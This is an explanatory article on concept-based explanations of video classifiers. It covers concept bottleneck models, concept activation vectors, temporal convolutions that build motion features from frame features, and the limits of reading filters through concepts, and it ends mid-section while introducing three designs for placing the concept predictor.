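# Explaining video classifiers through concepts: motion features built from image features, and what concepts leave out

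## What does it mean to explain a video classifier through concepts?

A video classifier scores a video for each class on a fixed list, such as "swimming", "running" or "playing tennis", and outputs the class with the highest score. These classifiers are now neural networks, and people can't read the reason for an output from the learned weights. Concept-based explanation tries to give that reason in terms people already use. For example, an explanation might be that a racket, a tennis court and an arm swinging through a stroke raised the score for "playing tennis". Researchers first developed this approach for still images. Video is harder because an action unfolds over time, while the concepts that are easiest to name are mostly things one can point to in a photograph.

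### From frames to class scores

A computer stores a video as a four-dimensional array of numbers: T frames, three colour channels, H rows and W columns of pixels. *Video Understanding*, a Stanford lecture (Fei-Fei, Adeli and colleagues, 2026), gives 16 frames of 112 by 112 pixels as a workable training clip. Such a clip contains about 600,000 numbers and lasts 3.2 seconds at five frames a second. For a longer video, one runs the network on several clips and averages the predictions.

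The simplest way to build a video classifier is to run a network made for photographs on every frame. The network turns each frame into a frame feature, a vector of numbers that summarises the frame's content. If the classifier then averages the frame features and computes the class scores from the average, it loses the order of the frames, so a clip of someone picking up a cup gets the same scores when it runs backwards. To keep the order, the classifier needs another component, such as a temporal convolution, a small set of learned weights that slides along time and combines the features of neighbouring frames.

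In their lecture, Fei-Fei and colleagues call the crudest method, classifying each frame separately and averaging the predictions, "often a very strong baseline". So a classifier can do well on many videos while ignoring movement, and we can't tell from a good score whether it ignored movement. They date the era of convolutional and recurrent networks to 2014–2021 and that of transformers to the years since. Concept methods apply to all of these networks because they need only a feature vector from some layer.

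### What a heat map leaves open

When a classifier labels a clip "playing tennis", a common way to explain the label is a heat map, or saliency map, which colours each pixel by its importance for the class score. In the basic version, the colour represents a derivative, which measures how much the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. Grad-CAM, a popular variant, computes the derivatives at a late layer of the network and projects the result back onto the picture.

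In *Exploring Explainability in Video Action Recognition*, Saha, Gupta and colleagues (2024) applied Grad-CAM to a video transformer and looked at clips of tennis. In one clip, the heatmap highlighted the moving rackets. In another, it highlighted the court in the background and missed the players, which raises the suspicion that the court alone produced the label. The first map doesn't show whether the classifier used motion, because a racket and its movement occupy the same pixels. The classifier could be responding to the stroke or to the presence of a racket in any single frame. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) make the same point about a bench press in *Disentangled Concepts Speak Louder Than Words*, where a highlighted barbell could stand for the object or for its path up and down.

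A heat map also covers only one clip, so understanding the class as a whole requires looking through many maps. This is tedious for images and, as Saha and colleagues note, impractical for videos. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, add that users cannot choose what a map highlights. They also cite work in which networks with random weights produced maps similar to those of trained networks.

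In a concept-based explanation, the user first names candidate concepts, and the method then estimates how much each one mattered. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example question "Did the 'human' concept matter?" A concept here is a property that a person can name or recognise and that serves as a unit of explanation. The definition includes recognition because people can often identify a movement at a glance but describe it badly. Lee and colleagues distinguish object, scene and motion concepts, which in the tennis clip are the racket, the court and the swing of the arm. The racket and court are also static cues, meaning that one frame is enough to show them. The set of concepts available to an explanation is its concept bank, and a property missing from the bank cannot appear in the explanation, however much it mattered.

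### Concept predictors and concept bottleneck models

To use concepts at all, one needs a way to get from a network's features to concepts. Let x be the feature vector of a video. A concept predictor is a function g that estimates from x how strongly each concept is present:

z = g(x)

Here z is a list of scores, one per concept. Often g is linear, so that each score is a weighted sum of the numbers in x. A second function h then computes the class from the scores:

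y = h(z)

A classifier built this way is called a concept bottleneck model because h receives only z. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues named the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), though they trace the idea to work on faces and animals from 2009. They tested it on knee x-rays, with ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs, and on photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour.

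Suppose a clip scores 0.9 for "racket", 0.8 for "court" and 0.7 for "arm swing", and that h is linear, with weights 1, 0.5 and 2 for the class "tennis swing". Lee and colleagues define a concept's contribution as its score times its weight. The contributions are then 0.9, 0.4 and 1.4, which add up to a class score of 2.7, with more than half coming from "arm swing". Setting "arm swing" to zero by hand lowers the class score to 1.3, and the model's answer changes if another class now scores higher. Koh and colleagues call this kind of edit an intervention. They stress that it shows how the model responds to a changed concept score, not what would happen if the concept itself changed in the world.

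The two functions can be trained in several ways, and the choice has consequences. Koh and colleagues compare three:

- In independent training, h learns from the true concept labels, although it will receive predicted scores later.
- In sequential training, g learns first and h then learns from its predictions.
- In joint training, both learn together, and errors in the class also reshape the concept scores.

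The joint model misclassified 19.9% of the bird photographs and the sequential model 24.3%, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network without concepts. On the x-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. Joint training thus recovers much of the lost accuracy, but because the class labels also influence the concept scores, it makes leakage more likely, meaning that the scores carry information about the class beyond what the concepts' names convey. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) recommends sequential training as a compromise because it reduces leakage and trains h on the same kind of scores that h receives in use.

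All three need concept labels for the training data, and paying people to label it is expensive. Many later models get their labels from CLIP, a network that matches images with text, or from language models. *A Composite Activation Function for Learning Stable Binary Representations* (2026) points out that the labels can be wrong for individual images. When they are wrong, g learns the errors along with the concept.

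### Concept activation vectors

Most networks in use have no concept layer. For these Kim and colleagues proposed the concept activation vector, which defines a concept by examples. To obtain one for "arm swing", one collects clips of swinging arms and a set of random clips, runs both through the trained network, and records the feature vector x of each clip at some chosen layer. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two groups. Its boundary is a plane (in many dimensions, a hyperplane) with the equation

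v · x + b = 0

The concept activation vector v is the normal to that plane, pointing to the side with the concept's examples. The further a clip's features lie in this direction, the more the clip resembles the examples, so v is also a linear predictor of the concept. Kim and colleagues used sets as small as 30 images and did not have to retrain the network.

The vector by itself shows that the features separate swinging arms from other things. Whether the class depends on this is a further question, and Kim and colleagues answer it with a derivative. If s(x) is the score that the rest of the network computes for "playing tennis", then

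S = ∇s(x) · v

is the rate at which the score rises when x moves a little in the direction of the concept. Their summary figure, the TCAV score (for "testing with concept activation vectors"), is the share of the class's examples for which S is positive.

However, as Kim and colleagues point out, any two sets of examples yield a vector, even two random ones. They therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with fresh random examples, and keep a concept only if its TCAV scores differ consistently from 0.5. This test filters out chance results, but it doesn't detect when the examples share more than the intended property. If every clip of a swinging arm came from a tennis court, the vector would consistently mix arm and court, and the concept could still pass the test.

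### Built-in and post hoc explanations

A bottleneck model has its explanation built in, because it has to predict the class from the concepts. A concept activation vector is used for post hoc explanation, which explains a trained network without changing how it classifies. *Now You See Me (CME)* (2020) contrasts generating models that rely on given concepts with analysing models that already exist.

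In the built-in kind, h receives only z, so a concept with zero weight for a class has no direct influence on that class's score. Anyone can check this by editing the concept's score. By contrast, Koh and colleagues consider a network that predicts the concepts and the class in separate branches, where editing a concept does not change the class. However, a bottleneck cannot establish that the score called "arm swing" tracks swinging arms. According to Koh and colleagues, the value of an intervention depends on how accurate the concept predictions are, and Margeloiu (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, doubts that the learned concepts correspond to anything meaningful in the image. A bottleneck model also does not explain the ordinary network that it replaces.

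A post hoc explanation addresses the network people use. It can show that the features carry information about a concept and that the class score is sensitive to it, but not how much the decision depended on properties nobody tested. It can also fail to find a concept in the features. When Koh and colleagues trained linear predictors on the features of an ordinary bird classifier, the predictors got 9.3% of the bird attributes wrong on average, against 3.4% for the sequential bottleneck model. A poor result is hard to interpret, because the network may lack the concept or may encode it in a form that a linear predictor cannot detect.

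Both kinds of explanation therefore need to be checked for faithfulness, the degree to which they describe what the network computes. A bottleneck model needs this check for the step from the video to the concept scores, while a post hoc method also needs it for the step from the concepts to the class.

### The datasets, and which of them need motion

Motion concepts can only matter when the classes in a dataset differ in motion, so the choice of dataset limits what a study can show about them. Seven datasets of labelled clips recur in this research.

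- KTH, from 2004, has 600 clips of six actions that actors staged against a static background.
- UCF101, which Soomro, Zamir and Shah (2012), in *UCF101*, assembled from YouTube, has 13,320 clips in 101 classes, "Tennis Swing" among them.
- HMDB51 has 6,766 clips from films and the web in 51 classes, which *Co-segmentation Inspired Attention Module for Video-based Computer Vision Tasks* (2021) sorts into facial actions and body movements, with and without objects or other people.
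- Kinetics, by Kay, Carreira and colleagues (2017), in *The Kinetics Human Action Video Dataset*, began with 306,245 YouTube clips of about ten seconds in 400 classes, and Smaira, Carreira and colleagues (2020), in *A Short Note on the Kinetics-700-2020 Human Action Dataset*, describe its growth to 700.
- HAA500, by Chung, Wuu and colleagues (2020), in *HAA500*, has 10,000 clips of 500 narrowly defined human actions, trimmed to the movement itself.
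- Breakfast contains cooking, with labels for fine-grained steps such as twisting a milk bottle cap.
- Something-Something V2 has 220,847 clips in 174 classes that are templates, such as "putting something onto something", and crowd workers acted them out with objects of their own choice.

The last of these is the most likely to need motion. Goyal, Ebrahimi Kahou and colleagues (2017), in *The "something something" video database for learning and evaluating visual common sense*, designed the first version because a single frame often gives away the label in other datasets. When any object can fill the "something" in a label, recognising a cup is little help in working out what happens to it. Mahdisoltani, Fleet and colleagues (2018), in *On the effectiveness of task granularity for transfer learning*, tested image networks on the second version. They got about 13% of the clips right from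 the middle frame alone and 17 to 18% by averaging over 48 frames, while a recurrent network, which processes the frames in order, got 29 to 32%. Chung and colleagues list results that allow a comparison with Kinetics. A model that averages over frames reaches 70.6% on Kinetics and 20.5% on the first Something-Something, while a model with convolutions over time and a separate input for motion reaches 71.6% and 41.6%. The two models differ in other ways too, but it is hard to see what besides the use of motion would double the accuracy on one dataset and add a single point on the other.

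*Only Time Can Tell* (Sevilla-Lara, Zha and colleagues, 2019) tested people instead. The researchers showed them video frames as slide shows in random order and counted a class as temporal if recognition dropped sharply, or if viewers often confused it with such a class. Only 32 of the 400 Kinetics classes qualified, including sneezing and ski jumping. In Something-Something, 18 of the 174 classes qualified, but under a stricter threshold, so the two counts are hard to compare. The researchers were surprised that people could still recognize many Something-Something classes from the shuffled frames. A person who sees a cup in a hand and a cup on a table can probably infer the action, which an average of frame features does not allow.

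There is less evidence for the other five datasets. On UCF101, in figures that Fei-Fei and colleagues reproduce, a network given single images reached 73% and one given only optical flow, the displacement of each pixel between frames, reached 83.7%, so either source alone is enough to classify most clips. KTH's static background should reveal little about the action, and Chung and colleagues chose existing clips with varied surroundings so that the scene would not identify the action. HMDB51's facial actions and Breakfast's cooking steps plausibly need motion. For the facial actions, the evidence is that sneezing and yawning were among the actions that viewers mixed up in Sevilla-Lara and colleagues' study.

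What an explanation must include depends on the labels as much as on the footage. Chung and colleagues object that a class like "Playing Tennis" groups forehand and backhand together. A court and a racket may be all a classifier needs to recognise that class, so an explanation that included only these could be correct. If the labels separate forehand from backhand, the explanation must also include the arm's movement. Can a concept describe that movement, in words or another form people recognise? And when the score for "arm swing" rises, has the network responded to the arm or to the court behind it?

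## How do temporal convolutions turn image features into motion features?

Suppose a door swings open over a five-frame clip, and one number in the frame feature measures how far open it is, taking the values 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. Each value describes the door at a single moment, so 0.5 means the door is half open, whether someone is opening it, closing it or has left it ajar. Telling these cases apart requires comparing frames. A temporal convolution makes that comparison with simple arithmetic that is easy to follow and can, to some extent, be interpreted in terms of concepts.

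### Why an average cannot tell opening from closing

The five readings, 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, average 0.5. Running the clip backwards reverses them, but the average stays the same because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. This is also true of every other number in the frame feature, so a classifier that averages frame features over the clip loses the order of the frames.

*RESUME* (2026), a paper on video language models, extends the point to any summary that treats the frames symmetrically. Its experiments use frozen features, which come from an encoder (the network that turns frames into numbers) whose weights no longer change. A symmetric summary built from the mean and the two end frames does not separate a clip from its reverse. Using the differences between successive frames, but ignoring when they occurred, separates the two clips only by the net change from start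 to finish. A sum that weights each difference by its time index does separate them. For the door, the differences are 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, and weighting them by 1, 2, 3 and 4 gives 2.5 forwards and −2.5 backwards. So the sequence of frame features still contains the order, which the pooling discards.

Attention can also ignore the order of frames. An attentive probe is a small classifier, trained on frozen features, that takes a weighted average of them and computes the weights from the features themselves. If a frame's weight depends only on what the frame shows, shuffling the frames doesn't change the probe's output. Ponbagavathi and Roitberg (2025), in *Order Matters*, tested this on what they call nearly symmetric actions, such as opening and closing a bottle. Reversing the frames at test time did not change the accuracy of attentive probing.

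One of their datasets, Drive&Act, shows people in cars, including clips of them opening and closing doors. The attentive probe recognised 94% of the clips in which someone closes the door from inside, but only 19% of those in which someone opens it, and it labelled 56% of the openings as closings. But for doors handled from outside the car, it got 71% of the openings and 73% of the closings right. Because the probe ignores order, it can only have done this with static cues. Perhaps the door is open for a larger part of the clip in one class, or the hand is in a different place. A classifier's ability to tell opening from closing is therefore weaker evidence of a motion feature than it seems.

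### A filter that subtracts

A temporal filter computes a new number y_t for each moment t from the frame features around it:

y_t = ReLU(b + Σ_k w_k · x_(t+k))

Here x_(t+k) is the feature of the frame k steps away, w_k is a vector of learned weights for that offset, and b is a constant. ReLU keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The weights are the same at every t, so the filter can detect a door opening at any time in the clip.

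For the door, suppose a filter covers the previous, current and next frames, with weights −1, 0 and +1 on door openness and b = 0. It gives 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 at the second frame, 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 at the third and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 at the fourth. (The first and last frames each lack a neighbour, so we skip them for now.) Played backwards, the clip gives −0.5, −0.6 and −0.5, and the ReLU turns all three into 0. The output is now a motion feature that is positive while the door opens and zero while it closes or stays still at any angle. To detect closing, the layer needs a second filter with the signs of the weights reversed.

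After this step, averaging over time does much less harm, because the outputs average 0.53 for the opening and 0 for the closing. *NAVIR* (2026), an audio-visual speech recogniser for robots, uses almost exactly this design. Its image encoder turns each frame into 128 numbers, which pass through three temporal convolutions with ReLUs and are then averaged over time into a single vector for the clip.

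The ReLU keeps opposite motions from cancelling when the outputs are averaged. Suppose the door opens and shuts again, with readings 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0. The subtraction gives 1, 0 and −1, which average to zero, the same as for a door that never moves. With the ReLU, the outputs are 1, 0 and 0, so the opening still contributes to the average. More generally, if a filter is linear, the average of its outputs depends only on the average frame feature, apart from small effects at the two ends of the clip. A linear temporal convolution followed by an average, with no nonlinearity between them, is therefore nearly as insensitive to frame order as the average alone.

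The output also depends on speed. If the same door takes twice as long to open, each step is about half as large, and so is the motion feature. If we sample only every other frame, the readings are 0, 0.5 and 1, and the filter gives 1. This kind of motion feature measures change per frame, so interpreting its value requires knowing the sampling rate.

### Covering longer spans

Three frames are too few for most actions. Stacking layers covers more frames, because the second layer combines outputs of the first, each of which already covers several frames. Dilation also extends the span, by leaving gaps between the frames that a filter combines. A filter with K weights per feature and dilation δ spans δ(K − 1) + 1 frames, and each further layer in a stack adds its own δ(K − 1). The three layers of width three in *NAVIR* span seven frames. With dilations of 1, 2 and 4, they would span fifteen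 with the same number of weights. Applied to the door with a dilation of 2, the filter (−1, 0, +1) compares the first frame with the fifth and gives 1, which captures the whole movement in a single output.

*Joint Class-Time Learning for Video Classification with Multi-Instance Partial-Label Learning* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses dilation in this way. Its classifier takes frame features from a frozen image network, projects them to a smaller set of hidden features, and smooths these with a three-frame average. For each frame, it then computes the difference from the previous frame and the difference to the next. Two temporal convolutions with five weights each run over these differences. One has dilation 1 and the other has dilation 2, so they span 5 and 9 positions. The two differences at each position together draw on five frames, so the convolutions cover 9 and 13 frames of the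 video.

The smoothing and the subtraction are both linear, so together they amount to one longer filter. The smoothed difference at time t is (x_(t+1) − x_(t−2))/3. Any number of stacked linear steps similarly reduces to one linear filter with a longer span. Stacked layers can compute something a single linear filter can't only if there is a nonlinearity between them.

With a ReLU between the two layers, the second layer can detect the order of movements. Suppose the first layer has one filter for opening and one for closing, and a unit in the second layer adds the opening output from one step earlier to the closing output from one step later, then subtracts 1.5. For a door that opens and then shuts, with readings 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0, both outputs are 1 and the unit gives 0.5. For a door that shuts and then opens, with readings 1, 0.5, 0, 0.5, 1, both outputs are 0 at those steps and the unit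 stays at zero. The unit therefore responds to "opened, then closed", which no single difference can express.

### Other ways of combining frames

Temporal convolution over frame features is one of several designs. Fei-Fei and colleagues begin with a cruder one, which joins all the frame features end to end and passes them to an ordinary network. This keeps the order of the frames, but each moment has its own weights, so the network has to learn to recognize an opening separately at the start and end of the clip. It also accepts only clips of a fixed length.

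A 3D convolution slides a small block of weights over the pixels of several frames, moving through time as well as across the picture. *Interpreting Video Features* (Mänttäri, Broomé and colleagues, 2020) describes this as treating time like a third spatial axis. It combines neighbouring frames earlier than a temporal convolution over finished frame features does, while fine detail about position is still available. Some of that detail is lost when an image network reduces a frame to a feature vector, as Mänttäri and colleagues note.

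I3D, a 3D network from 2017, took its starting weights from an image network. The method, called inflation, copies each two-dimensional filter once for every frame the new filter covers and divides the weights by the number of copies, as Fei-Fei and colleagues explain. On a video in which nothing moves, the inflated filter then gives the same output as the original. In Kinetics-400 results that they reproduce, a network already trained on photographs scored 62.2% when it classified frames one at a time and 71.1% after inflation. But a filter with identical weights for every frame only averages over time. At three frames, it turns the door readings into 0.23, 0.5 and 0.77, and the reversed clip gives the same numbers in reverse. To become sensitive to direction, the filter must learn unequal weights for different frames during training.

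Training does not always produce filters that subtract one frame from another. Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026), in *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, examined the filters in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about videos. Its first layer applies a 3D convolution to two frames at a time. The weights for the two frames were nearly identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.996, where 1 means the same direction, so the layer averages the frames and hardly subtracts them. In all 32 of the encoder's later layers, the attention between one pair of frames and another was zero, so the language model that receives the encoder's output has to compare frames that are further apart.

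Temporal shift is similar to temporal convolution but takes less computation. It moves some of the numbers in each frame feature one frame later and others one frame earlier. An ordinary image layer, applied to each frame separately, then mixes information from the previous, current and next frames. In the formula above, this is a filter of width three in which each number has a weight at only one offset. To subtract the door's earlier state from its later one, the network would need at least two numbers that encode how open the door is, one shifted and the other either unshifted or shifted the opposite way.

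A recurrent network instead keeps a hidden state and updates it with each new frame. As Mänttäri and colleagues stress, information in such a network flows only forwards in time, whereas a convolution can also use later frames.

Transformers that use temporal attention cut each frame into patches, represent every patch by a vector, and update each vector with a weighted average of information from other patches. In the divided form that Fei-Fei and colleagues describe, each patch first draws on the patches at the same place in other frames and then on the other patches in its own frame. For 16 frames of 196 patches, this means comparing each patch with about 212 patches instead of 3,136. The weights depend on the content of the clip, and even the first layer can cover the whole clip. Frame order has to be added separately, usually as a position code, a vector that marks when a frame occurs.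 Because the weights are never negative, one attention head cannot by itself subtract one frame from another. The network has to compute the difference from several heads, or from one head's output and the frame's own vector.

The choice between local and global modules also affects how features change over time. Zonneveld, Mettes and Groen (2025), in *Straightening of Natural Visual Sequences in Video DNNs*, compared 19 video networks, all trained on Kinetics-400. They traced the path of each network's features across the frames of 1,102 short videos and measured how sharply it bends, using the angle between successive difference vectors. In the late layers of several 3D convolutional networks, the path was straighter than that of the raw pixels. It was not straighter in any of the transformers or in the two convolutional networks that only aggregate frame features. When the path is straight,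 features change in the same direction throughout a movement, so a difference filter can detect the change with one fixed set of weights. If the path bends, the start and end of a door opening may need different filters. Earlier work that Zonneveld and colleagues cite found no straightening in standard image networks, so a single "door openness" number that rises steadily is an idealisation of what an image network supplies.

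They also found that shuffling the features in time did not make the path more irregular in TimeSformer, a transformer with attention across the whole clip. So it is unclear how much the feature at position t still describes moment t. The span formula at least limits which frames an output can depend on in a stack of convolutions.

### What recent systems put on top of a frozen encoder

When I3D and the recurrent networks were developed, researchers trained the whole video network for the task. Many systems from 2025 and 2026 instead freeze a large pretrained encoder and train only the layers on top of it. If the encoder processes one frame at a time, those layers have to compute all of the motion features.

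Two results from video language models show how little information about frame order image features carry before a model combines them across frames. In *Tracing the Arrow of Time* (2026), probes on three encoders that process each frame separately distinguished forward from reversed video with 49.5% to 50.7% accuracy, while people reached 89.2%. *ORDO* (2026) examined Molmo2-8B, which also encodes each frame separately. Linear probes on the encoder's pooled features predicted labels that depend on frame order with 53% accuracy, compared with 52.4% for always choosing the more common label. After the language model was trained with the encoder frozen, the same kind of probe reached 86% on the language model's internal features for the video. The language model must therefore have learned to compute the order from the encoder's features.

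For classification, the additions are much smaller. Ponbagavathi and Roitberg add a learned position code to every patch of a frame, then apply one layer of attention and an average, with 2.6 million trainable weights in total. On HRI-30, a dataset of people working with robots, their method STEP scored 87.0%, against 62.6% for attentive probing on the same frozen encoder. Its score fell to 42.3% when the frames were reversed, as expected if it uses order, since a reversed "pick up" looks like a "put down". On Drive&Act, it recognised 75% of the openings of a car door from inside, up from 19%, but recognition of the closings fell from 94% to 82%. Recognition of "putting on sunglasses" also dropped by 28 points.

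Orlova, Cavagnero and Dubbelman (2026), in *Towards Data-Efficient Video Pre-training with Frozen Image Foundation Models*, put recurrent modules on DINOv3, an image encoder. Three of their four modules are variants of Mamba, a state-space model. In its classical form, such a model keeps a hidden state and updates it at each frame:

h_t = A h_(t−1) + B x_t,  y_t = C h_t

Substituting the first equation into itself gives y_t as a sum of past frame features with weights C B, C A B, C A² B and so on. A classical state-space model is therefore a temporal convolution over past frames only, in which even old frames keep some weight. Mamba instead computes B and C from the current input, so the model can keep or drop information based on its content.

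They compare the module with encoders trained on video, using Something-Something V2, where recognition often requires motion. They freeze every encoder in the table and train a small readout for each, with attention over all frames.

| Encoder | Learned from | Module added | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-L | images | none | 55.9% |
| DINOv3-L | images | gated Mamba variant | 66.4% |
| VideoMAE-L | video | none | 62.7% |
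| V-JEPA-L | video | none | 66.0% |
| RVM-L | video | none | 66.7% |

The module raises the image encoder's accuracy by about ten points. Some of that gain may come from the module's extra trainable weights, but the readout in the first row already has position codes for time, so the baseline can also use frame order. When Orlova and colleagues swapped the image encoder for RVM's own frame encoder, which had learned from video, accuracy fell from 66.9% to 62.7%. A frame encoder trained on video seems to offer no special advantage here as long as a module above it combines the frames.

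Other systems start from an encoder that processes several frames together, so its features already contain some motion information. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) puts a probe of four transformer blocks on such an encoder. *MV-JEPA* (2026) lists the published result for the large version of V-JEPA 2 on Something-Something V2 as 73.7%. That is well above the figures in the table, though the encoders, inputs and probes differ too much for an exact comparison. *W2Rep* (2026) uses one model in two ways, either averaging eight separately encoded frames or encoding the eight frames jointly.

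According to *DejaVid* (Ho and Madden, 2025), large video encoders typically process a long video as several clips and average the results, which still loses the order of events across clips. *DejaVid* replaces the average with learned weights for each time step and each feature.

Temporal convolutions are still used in *NAVIR* and in the encoder by Shen and colleagues, where a two-way Mamba follows them. When Shen and colleagues removed the whole encoder, accuracy on Breakfast fell from 66.4% to 57.1% with DINOv3 features and from 52.2% to 35.4% with features from ResNet, an older image network. With features from VideoMAEv2, which encodes clips, it fell only from 77.4% to 75.6%. The frame features therefore gained most from the temporal module on Breakfast, as one would expect if they lack motion. These figures come from a single split of the data, and results on another dataset, FineAction,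 were mixed. There, the VideoMAEv2 version did better without the encoder (96.7% against 92.4%), while a version with features from the 3D network SlowFast lost 26 points.

### Reading a filter through concepts

The weights of the door filter are easy to interpret because the example has only one number per frame and that number has a name. Real frame features have hundreds of numbers without names. Concept vectors offer a way to translate. Suppose that each concept j in the bank has a direction v_j in feature space, and write the frame feature as a mixture of these directions:

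x_t = Σ_j a_(t,j) v_j + r_t

The coefficient a_(t,j) says how much of concept j there is in frame t, and the residual r_t is whatever the bank does not account for. Putting this into the filter, before the ReLU, gives

b + Σ_k Σ_j (w_k · v_j) a_(t+k,j) + Σ_k w_k · r_(t+k)

The result needs no experiment, because it follows from the linearity of the sum. The number w_k · v_j is the weight that the filter gives to concept j at time offset k, and a filter's numbers for all concepts and offsets make a small table. Here is an invented one for a filter that responds to a car door opening:

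| Concept | Frame before | Same frame | Frame after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door openness | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Hand on handle | +0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Car interior | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |

The first row is the door filter from before. The second adds something if a hand was on the handle one frame earlier. The third has equal weights, so it adds the same amount as long as the car interior is in view, whether or not anything moves.

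The sum of a row gives the filter's response to a concept that stays constant. If the row sums to zero, like the first, the filter responds only to changes in that concept. A row with equal entries describes a static cue, even in a temporal filter, because it responds only to the concept's presence. Most rows will mix the two, and any row can be split into its average, which captures presence, and the deviations from that average, which capture change.

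Now suppose the hand is on the handle in the first three frames and the interior is in view throughout, with b = 0 and no residual. At the third frame the door contributes 0.6, the hand 0.5 and the interior 0.3, for a total of 1.4. If the filter's actual value there were 1.7, the missing 0.3 would have come through the residual, from something the bank doesn't name. When the clip runs backwards, the total at the third frame is −0.3, so the ReLU gives zero. But at the fourth frame of the reversed clip, the door contributes −0.5, the hand +0.5 and the interior +0.3, so the filter for opening doors gives 0.3 while the door is closing. Someone who looked only at clips with high outputs would probably name this filter "door opening" and miss that the hand and the car's interior can also activate it.

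The table is also related to the concept activation vectors of Kim and colleagues. For a single temporal filter whose ReLU is not at zero, their derivative in the direction of concept j is w_k · v_j when only the frame at offset k moves. The table adds a separate value for each offset. If all three frames moved together along "door openness", the effects −1, 0 and +1 would cancel, and the concept would appear not to matter to a filter that depends on it heavily.

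Sethuraman and colleagues do a similar reading when they inspect temporal filters directly, but they compare the weights for one frame with those for the next and don't break them down by concept. Their result would appear in such a table as rows with nearly equal entries.

### Where the reading fails

The decomposition is exact, but it uses the coefficients a, whereas people usually have scores from concept predictors. A linear predictor computes v_j · x_t, which equals a_(t,j) only when the concept vectors are orthonormal (each of length one and at right angles to all the others) and the residual is also at right angles to them. The vectors for concepts that tend to occur together seldom meet these conditions. Suppose "door openness" has the direction (1, 0) and "hand on handle" has the direction (0.6, 0.8). Both have length one, but they are not at right angles. If the door stays shut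 and a hand appears in the third frame, the door predictor's scores are 0, 0, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6. Applying the door's row of the table to these scores gives 0.6 at the second and third frames, as much as the real opening gave at its peak.

One can recover the right coefficients by fitting all the concepts together. If V is the matrix with the concept vectors as its columns, the least-squares solution is

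a = (VᵀV)⁻¹ Vᵀx

In the example, this returns 0 for the door and 1 for the hand. It works only if no concept vector is a combination of the others. If the bank has more concepts than the feature has numbers, many sets of coefficients fit equally well, and each gives a different explanation of the same filter. Nearly parallel vectors make the coefficients unstable, and taking differences between frames can make the noise worse.

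Motion information can also be lost before the temporal filter is applied, because many image networks average over the picture to get one vector per frame. Suppose a ball moves through three patches from left to right. Each frame has a ball in one of its three patches, so the averaged feature is the same in all three frames, and no temporal filter can recover the direction of travel. The door example avoids this problem because each frame shows how open the door is. The ball only changes position, as do the objects in Something-Something classes like "moving something from left to right". In practice, some trace of position may survive the averaging, because image networks often encode where a thing is along with what it is, but this isn't guaranteed.

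Orlova and colleagues keep the patches separate, which helps. Their simplest module follows each patch through time on its own and reaches 63.3% on Something-Something V2. A version that also lets the patches within each frame exchange information reaches 66.4%. With separate patches, the concept table needs a row for each concept at each place, such as "ball on the left". This makes the table longer but may let it show direction.

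The features can also change when nothing in the scene moves. Suppose the video cuts from a shut door to an open one, with readings 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. The filter gives 1 at the second and third frames, more than the 0.6 it gave for a real opening. Smoothing can make the cut harder to notice. The three-frame average that Shen and colleagues use turns these readings into 0, 0.33, 0.67, 1, 1, which looks like a door opening at a steady pace. The start of a clip can also produce a false change. If the network fills in the missing frame before the start with zeros, as many do, a clip that begins with an open door starts with a jump from 0. The reversed clip, in which the door closes, therefore gives an "opening" output of 0.8 at its first frame. Shen and colleagues avoid this by repeating the end frames and setting the differences at the edges to zero.

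Camera movement is the more common case. As a camera pans towards a door, more of its open side may come into view, so door openness rises though the door is still. Sometimes camera movement is what the network should recognise. Something-Something has classes for turning the camera left, right, up and down while filming something, and the I3D network that Mänttäri and colleagues trained recognised the left and right turns better than almost all the other classes they list, with F1 scores (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.94 and 0.91. To separate camera movement from object movement in general, a network has to compare different parts of the picture, because a pan shifts the whole picture while a moving door changes only part of it. Sethuraman and colleagues looked for camera movement in the features of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's encoder and found little. A linear probe that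 had to choose between two directions of panning and two of zooming was right 39.3% of the time, where guessing gives 25%. They attribute this to the small patches the encoder starts from. In such features, camera movement can change a concept's score without a clear sign that the camera caused the change.

The last difficulty is that contributions add up before the ReLU but not after it. In the example of the opening door, the contributions at the third frame were 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, so if b is −1, the output is 0.4. Removing either the door's or the hand's contribution reduces the output to zero, and removing the interior's reduces it to 0.1. Measured this way, the three concepts account for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3 of an output that is only 0.4, and there is no single correct way to divide it among them. The inputs to a second layer are outputs of ReLUs, so a table for that layer would list first-layer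 filters, which would connect it to concepts only indirectly.

So the reading is exact for the first temporal filter applied directly to the frame features, but few current systems have one. Even the convolutions of Shen and colleagues come after a normalisation step and a nonlinear projection, so a concept direction in the original DINOv3 features has no fixed weight in them. In attention and Mamba, the weights themselves depend on the input. We can compute a table from the weights for one clip, but the next clip will have a different table.

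## Can a classifier be made to decide through concepts over time?

If a trained network's temporal filters can't be interpreted through concepts, a designer can instead build the concepts into the classifier, as concept bottleneck models do for photographs. A video classifier also has a temporal module, so the designer must decide whether to put the concept predictor before, after or beside that module. This choice determines what the concepts can describe and how much of the classifier's decision they account for.

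### Three places for the concept predictor

Let x_1, …, x_T be the features of T frames or windows, where a window is a short stretch of video treated as one time step. Let m be the temporal module, g the concept predictor and h the function that computes the class. The three designs are then:

- Before: z_t = g(x_t), and y = h(m(z_1, …, z_T))
- After: z = g(m(x_1, …, x_T)), and y = h(z)
- Beside: u = m(x_1, …, x_T), with y = h(u) and z = g(u)

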